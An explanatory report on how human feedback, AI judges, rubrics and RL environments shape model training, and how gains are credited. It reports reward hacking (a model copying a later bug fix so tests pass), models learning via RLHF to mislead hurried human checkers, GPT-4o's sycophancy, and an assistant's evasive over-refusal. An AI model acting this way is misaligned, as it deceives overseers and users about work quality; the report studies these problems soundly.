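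Training on these checks thus seems mostly to make an image model more reliable at what it could already do, as reinforcement learning often does for language models in mathematics. The trained model did solve 20 prompts that the original had failed in all 128 attempts, but the original solved half of those when given 1,024 attempts.

Bhatnagar also had people check the automatic judges. People compared one picture from the trained model with the best of 16 from the original, chosen by a vision-language model. In the first check, they found the trained model 5.5 percentage points ahead. The lead was almost twice as large with a judge based on object detection, as the training reward was, and zero with a vision-language judge. This is a reason to trust the Arena votes for FLUX.2-dev more than the win rates from Gemini and GPT-5.4, which differ by almost nine points for the final model.

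Company reports rarely allow a comparison between training stages. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* describes what each stage was meant to improve but does not give a separate human score for each. *Seedream 2.0* illustrates the effect of RLHF with sample pictures and curves of rising reward, but the reward would also rise if the model were exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The same report says that the stage before RLHF, fine-tuning on artistic images, made pictures more beautiful but worse at matching the prompt, so ByteDance had to change the mix of training data.

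### Larger models and better captions

The evidence on model size is limited. FLUX.1-dev scored 970 in Arena's February 2026 results, as copied in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), about 163 points below the original FLUX.2-dev's score in September. FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, according to *RubricRL* (2025), and FLUX.2-dev has 32 billion. But the newer model may also have had better data, better captions and more post-training, so the 163-point gap at best reflects the combined effect of all the changes between the two models.

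Size doesn't determine quality across different developers' models. Ideogram-4 has only 9.3 billion parameters, yet before the extra training it scored 71 points more than FLUX.2-dev, about as much as FLUX.2-dev gained from votes and checklists together. A larger version of Ideogram-4 might still do better.

An image model learns what words mean from the captions on its training pictures. Modern captions are long and detailed, while most users type a few words, so many developers use a language model to expand the user's prompt into something closer to a training caption. In *Seedream 2.0*, ByteDance credits this step with a 30% improvement in visual appeal and a 5% improvement in how well images match the prompt.

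*Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) tested expanded prompts without changing the image model. They raised Qwen-Image-2.1's overall score on a benchmark from 54.4 to 61.5. Creative generation improved by almost 16 points, but fidelity to the real world improved by only about 4. Much of the apparent improvement in an image model can therefore come from better prompts. Ban and colleagues used expanded prompts for both versions of FLUX.2-dev in their tests with model judges, so those win rates don't include this benefit.

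People also help improve the prompts. For Seedream 2.0, they rewrote users' prompts by hand until the image model produced a good picture, and the language model learned from the successful versions. ByteDance then trained the language model on pairs of prompts that had led to better and worse pictures. These experiments measure the effect of richer prompts when the image model is used, but they don't show how much worse the model would be if its training pictures had come with poorer captions.

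None of these studies divides the progress of image models among computing power, algorithms, data, captions and human feedback. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* attributes the model's advance over the previous version to improvements across the whole pipeline, without giving separate figures for each. The published gains can't simply be added up, since some are in Arena points, some in percentages of visual appeal and others in benchmark scores. To divide the credit, a developer would have to train versions of one model that differ in size, captions and amount of feedback, and have the same people judge them all.

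## When does more human feedback stop helping?

When FLUX.2-dev was trained on votes alone, its reward kept rising while its pictures got worse. Training past the point where a higher reward goes with worse outputs is called overoptimisation, and it happens in language models too. A reward model estimates what people like from a limited number of judgments, so it overrates some outputs. Training pushes the image or language model towards the outputs that score highest. At first these are mostly better outputs, but as training continues, more of them are overrated.

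Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain part of this with a simple model. Suppose an answer's reward is its true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better. Such random errors slow improvement but can't reverse it. The outputs probably get worse only if the reward model is systematically wrong. For instance, it may have learned to reward length, and continue to do so for answers far longer than any that people compared.

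### The first measurement

Tracking this with human votes would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

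They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score follows

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d),

where a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors take over. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model.

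For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and only 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with a test up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b and a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, but beyond that, more comparisons helped. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially.

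The experiment measures how far a reward model departs from the labels, but not how far the labels may depart from what people want. This is a large gap, which the paper acknowledges.

### Later tests

DPO has the same problem even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits win rates judged by GPT-4 for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. Larger models seem to overoptimise less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result that a model with 6.9 billion parameters does so less than one with 1 billion.

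Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their theory gives an upper limit of

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in answer quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles picking the tallest person from a crowd. On a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. More comparisons let a model choose from a longer list of answers, but lengthening the list helps less and less. If the gain grows as √(log M), going from 100,000 comparisons to a million adds only about 10%.

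Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in the gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. A logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the curve clearly flattens. They have not yet tested the formula with human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the reward.

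Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models on creative writing. Their gold judge learned from votes on Reddit stories, and smaller judges learned from the gold judge. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter writing model was trained with a smaller judge of the same size. Its rating from the gold judge rose to 803, then fell to 501. With the same kind of judge, an 8-billion-parameter writing model peaked after about 130 steps, compared with about 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Larger models may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Gao and colleagues saw no such effect in the two model sizes they compared.

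A more accurate reward model did not always produce a better writing model. One reward model agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of a fixed set of story pairs. After more training it agreed on 82.3%, but the writing model trained with it was worse than the one trained with the earlier version. A developer who picks a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test may therefore pick the wrong one.

### Disagreement and haste

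If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, even a perfect reward model can predict only 60% of individual votes. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and professionals don't necessarily agree more often. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five designers compared posters, logos and other designs from four image models. The average designer sided with the panel's majority on 74.1% of pairs. But five people voting at random would score about 69%, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

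The designers split three to two on almost half the pairs. A model that could only guess on those pairs but got the rest right would match the majority 76.7% of the time. Existing reward models scored well below this limit. HPSv2.1 reached 54.3% and PickScore 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%.

Much of this disagreement is about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one public dataset of chatbot answers and 24% in another. Length played a part in about 40% of the disagreements the team examined. For example, two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift ran to 356 and 53 words. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% to 24%. Standard reward models still scored one answer much higher than the other when annotators disagreed.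 Collecting more votes would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't make people agree.

Other disagreement comes from unreliable answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators who often contradicted themselves, which flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Hasty votes are harder to remove because standard preference datasets don't record how long each judgment took, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out.

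Rushed checking also affects what the model learns, because training doesn't penalize mistakes that raters don't have time to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at either task. The rate at which people approved its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

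### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased the flattery.

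Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of them measured flattery, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those results and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

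Gao and colleagues could not measure this gap. A model that predicted the thumbs ratings perfectly would not have helped, and might have produced even more flattery. People rate one answer at a time, so their ratings can miss harm that builds up over many conversations. But this explanation is OpenAI's early assessment, which doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

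### Picking the winner on Arena

A developer can also raise a preference score without more training, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that people like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

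Part of the benefit is luck. The team submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high by chance alone. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

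Arena replied that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and said the advantage fades as new users vote. Its estimate of the effect of luck is compatible with the simulation's, because more votes mean smaller random errors. Arena also said that any developer may test multiple versions and that the two scores for the same model were within the margin of error. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that Arena's first response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

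Arena argues that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that it is useful to help developers find their best one. This seems right once enough new votes have come in. People's judgments have then improved the released product, even though no model was trained on them.

### Less varied outputs

Preference training also tends to make outputs more alike, and the formulas for RLHF show why. Suppose a model gives short and long answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer the short ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With the penalty constant β at 0.1, the ideal trained model gives short answers 58 times as often as long ones, so fewer than 2% of its answers are long even though 40% of people prefer long ones.

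In an extreme case, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories by one of their highest-rated writers began with the same line. The judge compared two stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not detect repetition across prompts.

Image models have the same problem, as the tests of Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty showed. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (Chiang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared three penalties for drifting from the starting model. None was best on every measure of variety, and for one of the two image models the differences were tiny. The paper compared trained versions only with each other, so the results don't show how much variety the training removed.

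Someone who wants one good answer may never notice the loss. It matters more to a person who asks for ten story ideas, or to a developer who generates many attempts and keeps the best.

### How well the remedies work

Collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs addresses the cause, because the new reward model is trained on outputs that the old one scored too highly. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the gain. At the point where a single round would peak, the second round adds 69% of the original gain, the third 41% and the fourth 29%. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and did not test the prediction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time. The judge has to be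 trained on the new comparisons. Raychev and colleagues gave their judges new stories throughout training but did not update the judges, and some of the writers still got worse.

Larger reward models help too. With a 4-billion-parameter writer, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold rating from 1488 to 1719. Both judges answered without written reasoning. But the gold judge was a related model of the same type, so it may have shared some of the smaller judges' preferences.

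Limits on how far a model drifts from its starting point mostly prevent damage. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. A tight limit can also block real improvement. When Raychev and colleagues loosened theirs by reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests that the allowed drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a limit that suits a small dataset will be too strict for a large one.

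Rubrics replace one overall verdict with narrower questions, which people often find easier to agree on. The designers in *TASTE* agreed about twice as much on whether a design contained the right text as on whether its colours were harmonious. Checklists also fixed the vote-based training of FLUX.2-dev. Rubrics help least with matters of taste, and models can learn to exploit an automatic grader that uses them. Similarly, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that verified labels and clear guidelines substantially improved reward models, although some preferences remained ill-defined.

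### What a higher preference score is worth

Singh and colleagues also tested how training on Arena data affects a model's other abilities. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

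Arena objects that a model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows how much the credit given to the Arena data depends on the choice of test. The data would be worth a great deal of extra computing power if measured by ArenaHard, but nothing if measured by MMLU. Neither test is enough, because MMLU doesn't measure real improvements in how well an answer fits the request, while a preference score can rise through flattery, familiar prompts or mistakes that nobody had time to find. A preference gain is better evidence of capability when the model also improves on tasks with checkable answers.

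Because the curves flatten, doubling the number of a developer's comparisons might barely improve its model, even though removing them all could do serious damage. Human feedback can therefore be essential to a model and still explain little of its improvement over the previous version, if both versions had plenty of it.

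## How much of the feedback still comes from people?

In RLHF, a reward model already does most of the grading, and people supply only the comparisons it learns from. Developers have since found ways to train models without many of those comparisons. They still hire many people, but more of these workers' time now goes to tasks done before the model writes anything.

### Written principles and AI judges

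Anthropic trained an early assistant on crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness and harm. The crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harm with about ten written principles.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer, and repeated this with other principles. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final answers.

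The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picked the one that better satisfied a principle. The team trained a reward model on these choices and the human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison isn't quite even, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the earlier labelers had rewarded evasiveness. The difference also shows a practical advantage of written principles, since a developer can change one without collecting new human labels.

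People still chose the principles and made all the judgments of helpfulness. Crowdworkers had also written harmful prompts while trying to bait earlier models.

### AI labels against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels directly. For each of three tasks, the team trained a small Google model once on human choices and once on a larger model's choices. The larger model's choice could depend on which answer came first, so the team showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. People judged the finished models.

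| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the model before reinforcement learning | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the same starting point | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless (64% before) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's accuracy on people's choices, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Reward model's accuracy, helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy, harmlessness | 69.7% | 72.1% |

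The AI labels worked about as well as the human ones on the first two tasks and better on harmlessness, at less than a tenth of the cost. Training on either kind of label also made summaries longer. Adjusting for length lowered the win rates for summaries to 59% and 61%, so more than half of each gain may have come from length.

The reward models fitted to AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those fitted to human labels, but people liked the models they produced just as much. Similarly, in the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a more accurate judge trained a worse writer.

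All three tasks suit a model judge because the text contains everything needed to judge it. The result is weaker evidence for tasks like drafting medical notes, where the clinicians who edited the drafts often had information the model lacked.

### When human labels still add something

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on human and AI labels combined. The resulting model beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. AI labels alone had reached 71% in the main experiment, so there is no sign that combining the two helped.

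Human labels should matter more when the AI judge is more biased, because collecting more AI labels averages out random errors but not bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers but a model judge picks them only half the time. Even with a million AI labels, the estimate would be off by 10 percentage points. The typical error of n human votes is √(0.6 × 0.4/n), which is 10 points with 24 votes. If the judge were off by only 2 points, it would take 600 human votes to match it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the AI judge's bias, and its effect on later training, as a key question.

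A small number of human labels can also help test the judge. Lee and colleagues used a few thousand to compare prompts for theirs. A more detailed prompt, which also asked for reasoning, raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%. When people compared summaries from models trained with each prompt, they preferred those from the better prompt 59% of the time. The human labels improved the result even though the reward model was not trained on them.

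Other studies found that the value of human labels depends on how they are used. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe of a model's internal activity to spread a few human labels to many unlabelled pairs. When people compared the resulting models with models trained on 50,000 original labels, the spread labels gave worse results with DPO but better results with IPO, a related method that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The human test was small, so the size of either difference is uncertain.

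*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and AI labels for training hate-speech classifiers, a simpler task than training a chatbot. With 3,800 labels from each source, classifiers trained on a GPT model's labels performed as well as those trained on human labels or slightly better, while those trained on a Qwen model's labels performed slightly worse. With 24,774 GPT labels, which cost a tenth as much as the human set, three of the four classifiers performed better than their human-trained versions, and the fourth performed worse.

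Many developers therefore save human effort for the hard cases. *CoAct* (2026) sends people the pairs on which a model's own answers are least consistent, plus a sample of those where it seems confident. Before a group of AI judges votes on a pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows them similar pairs that people have already labelled as examples, so one human label can influence many AI labels.

### Verifiable rewards

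Training can do without a judge of quality when the model's answers can be checked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct results and the right format. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a known one, and in programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so over 10,400 steps the program scored about 5.3 million attempts, more than any person could have read.

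DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that models exploit them during long training. It also left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check at the time.

To train the full R1 model, DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with automatic checks. Many came from older human work, such as competition problems and GitHub bug reports. Some contest sites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had a model write new ones. DeepSeek then used correct solutions to remove faulty tests and incorrect solutions to find tests that caught mistakes.

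R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and first fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. To make these examples, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same style, and annotators checked the results.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | After 800,000 mixed examples | Finished R1 |
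|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The model trained on a few thousand readable examples scored about twice as high as R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, but much lower in mathematics. The largest later gain in chat came in the last stage, when DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used these reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them.

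Another DeepSeek model, rather than people, made the helpfulness judgments behind this result. It judged each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The judging prompt followed the ArenaHard format, and models do the scoring in both chat tests. The gains may therefore partly reflect training toward the kinds of answers that model judges score highly.

DeepSeek concluded that the key to reasoning is "the provision of hard reasoning questions", along with reliable checks and enough computing power, rather than "large-scale human annotation", though someone still has to supply the questions.

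### Rubrics graded by models

Many requests have no single right answer to check, so developers have models grade the results against rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which each criterion has a weight and a judge model decides whether the answer meets it:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose a rubric for a question about a contract gives 5 points for taking the total from the signed version, 3 for naming the payment date and 2 for fitting on one page, and subtracts 4 for citing a clause that doesn't exist. An answer that has the right total and fits on one page but cites a nonexistent clause scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 0.3. Without that citation, it would score 0.7.

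*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training experiment with 402 prompts and about seven expert-written criteria for each. A Gemini model graded the answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model's average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the training prompts, then fell over the next two. A check with a different judge showed a change in the same direction but was inconclusive.

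Experts take a long time to write rubrics, so developers are automating this step too. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model drafts several rubrics and keeps the one that best separates good answers from bad ones. The model then adds missing criteria and removes weak ones. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than those from the best rival method did. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with these rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, than one trained with a rival's automatic rubrics. Neither result shows that automatic rubrics are as good as expert ones, which served as the standard in the first comparison. The researchers work at Handshake AI, a company that also recruits experts to train models.

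*Writer-R1* (2026) compares automatic rubrics with human-curated ones by having three DeepSeek models use each kind to revise their writing. The automatic rubrics did equally well for one model and slightly better for the other two. But guiding a single revision is easier than guiding thousands of training steps, during which a model can learn to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out.

Researchers also disagree about how accurate the grader has to be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. As with reward models, this is more plausible for random errors than for consistent ones.

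### Building environments and tasks

Models that use software need to practise in reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Barber and Denain described these environments for Epoch AI in January 2026, drawing on interviews and written answers from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build them. An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files, programs or simulated websites that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader.

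For example, the environment might be a copy of Excel, and the task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. A copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, but a programming environment often has only one. The environment might be a software project with a bug and some failing tests. The model tries to fix the bug, and the grader reruns the tests.

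This kind of practice can take place on a very large scale. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trained in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated simulated computers.

Tasks must be difficult but not impossible. The GRPO method compares attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that k attempts include both a success and a failure is

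1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, 16 attempts have only a 28% chance of including both a success and a failure. With 64 attempts, the chance rises to 73%. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

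Some tasks that are too hard at first become useful later in training. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time and moving on to harder ones. A developer can reuse a task with many models, but only until it becomes too easy for them. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of harder tasks as models improve.

Models can also write some of the training tasks. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), models rewrite a planned sequence of steps as a vague request, which stronger models then attempt. Another model writes a rubric from the steps the stronger models completed, and the system discards the task if they left too many steps undone. This removes most of the human work, but the stronger models' abilities limit what the tasks can teach.

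### How models cheat graders

A grader checks for signs of success, and a model may learn to produce those signs without doing the work. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of a task. In one example, a model asked to fix a bug finds a programmer's eventual fix in the project's later history and copies it. The tests pass, so the grader gives it full marks. A model with web access may search for a published solution instead.

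Graders can also reward poor work without any cheating. Many programs may pass the same tests, although an experienced engineer would prefer some for their design. Simulated websites are often full of bugs, and one researcher considered many of the environments for sale useless.

Models have become less prone to reward hacking, but it was still a top concern in early 2026. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Much of this work presumably involves looking at high-scoring attempts to see whether the model really did the task, which is similar to what RLHF labelers do.

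### What developers reported in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the clearest move away from human votes. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which grades its own answers against rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek says this works better and needs only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations". However, a model grading its own work may overlook the faults it tends to produce. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a similar method, which combines verifiable rewards with the model's criticism of its own outputs.

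Other developers still use human preferences directly, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat specialist. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic says it hires workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Image developers seem to depend more on people's judgments, as the Qwen team did for Qwen-Image-2.0, probably because they can automatically check how many objects a picture contains but not whether it is beautiful.

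These accounts list the kinds of signal but not their proportions. Even a count of labels wouldn't show how much of the feedback comes from people, because one human-written test may be used to grade thousands of attempts, while a vote covers only one pair of outputs.

People still judge models' outputs, but their work has changed, and some of the judging has become more specialised. Scale AI, which sells labels and environments, reports that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve RL environments. According to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, AI companies are recruiting screenwriters, doctors, litigators and air traffic controllers. One psychiatry job includes designing clinical scenarios and judging models' answers. Developers still pay generalists to look for errors in AI search results.

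### Should writing tasks count as human feedback?

The best argument for counting the work of writing graders as human feedback is that a grader applies a person's idea of success. An expert who writes a test decides in advance which attempts should succeed, much as a labeler does afterwards. The same companies often employ both. Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labeled data and now sell environments as well. When builders adjust a task's difficulty or repair a grader that a model has cheated, they are also responding to what models do, which comes close to feedback in the narrow sense.

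A mathematics problem with an answer is the same in a textbook as in an RL environment, and its writer hasn't judged anything a model did, which makes it look like data rather than feedback. Developers also use models' successful attempts in environments as examples in mid-training, where they are hard to distinguish from other training text. Barber and Denain note that people in the field usually treat RLHF and RL environments as separate categories.

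Algorithms arguably deserve credit too. Programming contest problems had been available for years before reinforcement learning used them to generate millions of graded attempts. The people who wrote the problems did no extra work, so the new gain seems to come from the training method and the computing power behind it.

Human feedback in the broad sense includes only what people write for training, so an expert's rubric for a data vendor counts but an old contest problem doesn't. By this rule, R1-Zero used very little human feedback, even though it learned from problems and answers that people had written. The rule can seem arbitrary, since the same problems would have counted if DeepSeek had commissioned them. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, because developers rarely say who wrote their tasks. Even the companies that pay for the tasks may not know. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees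 worried that contractors were having language models write them.

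## How can a gain be credited to one input?

Studies report gains in different units, such as win rates and exam scores, so researchers usually convert them into training compute and then divide the total among the inputs. Each way of doing this rests on assumptions that can greatly change the answer.

### Converting a gain into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement. They score a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement, then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C.

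Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points on some test, and feedback adds 5. Feedback then adds half as many points as a tenfold rise in compute, so its gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. In general, the gain is 10^(g/s), where g is the number of points the improvement adds and s is the number a tenfold rise in compute adds.

This formula assumes that every tenfold rise adds the same number of points, which stops being true as scores approach 100%. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro by about 2.2. On that curve, a five-point gain is equivalent to 1.8 times the compute if it starts at 50%, and almost 9 times if it starts at 90%.

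Often there is no suitable larger model to compare with, so Davidson and colleagues can give only a minimum for the gain. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and other tools beat GPT-3 on some mathematics tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in compute.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's training produced a gain of more than 3,900 in following instructions, but no gain on many standard language tests. Averaging these results into one number for human feedback would be misleading. The researchers count the compute for fine-tuning and for answering separately, and they leave out the cost of human labour.

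Developers who are improving pretraining can use a more precise yardstick, the model's average error in predicting held-out text, known as its loss. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a series of models of increasing size and fitting the curve

L = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the loss, C is the compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. If a changed recipe reaches loss L with compute C, its gain is

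(1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b).

If the slope b is −0.1, cutting the removable part of the loss by 5% is equivalent to using 0.95^(−10), or 1.67, times the compute. If b is −0.05, the same cut is equivalent to using 2.8 times the compute, so a modest error in the slope makes a large difference to the estimate. Reflection AI treats gains or losses of less than 5% in compute efficiency as noise.

Loss is a poor measure of preference training, which isn't meant to make a model better at predicting web pages. Studies of feedback therefore have to use test scores or votes, which are noisier. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a study of network designs, reports that compute multipliers based on accuracy fluctuate more than those based on loss.

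### Dividing up effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better software. If a new model uses 4 times the compute of the last one, and better software makes each operation as useful as 3 were before, effective compute is 12 times as large.

Because the two factors multiply, researchers divide the credit using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Compute's share is log 4 / log 12, or 56%, and software's is log 3 / log 12, or 44%. Researchers can also calculate a share for human feedback if its gain has been measured. If feedback accounts for a factor of 1.5 within software's factor of 3, its share is log 1.5 / log 12, or 16%, and other software gets the remaining 28%.

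These are shares of the growth in effective compute, which may not match shares of the improvement that users notice. They also reflect only what changed between the two models, so feedback gets a share of zero if both models had the same amount of it.

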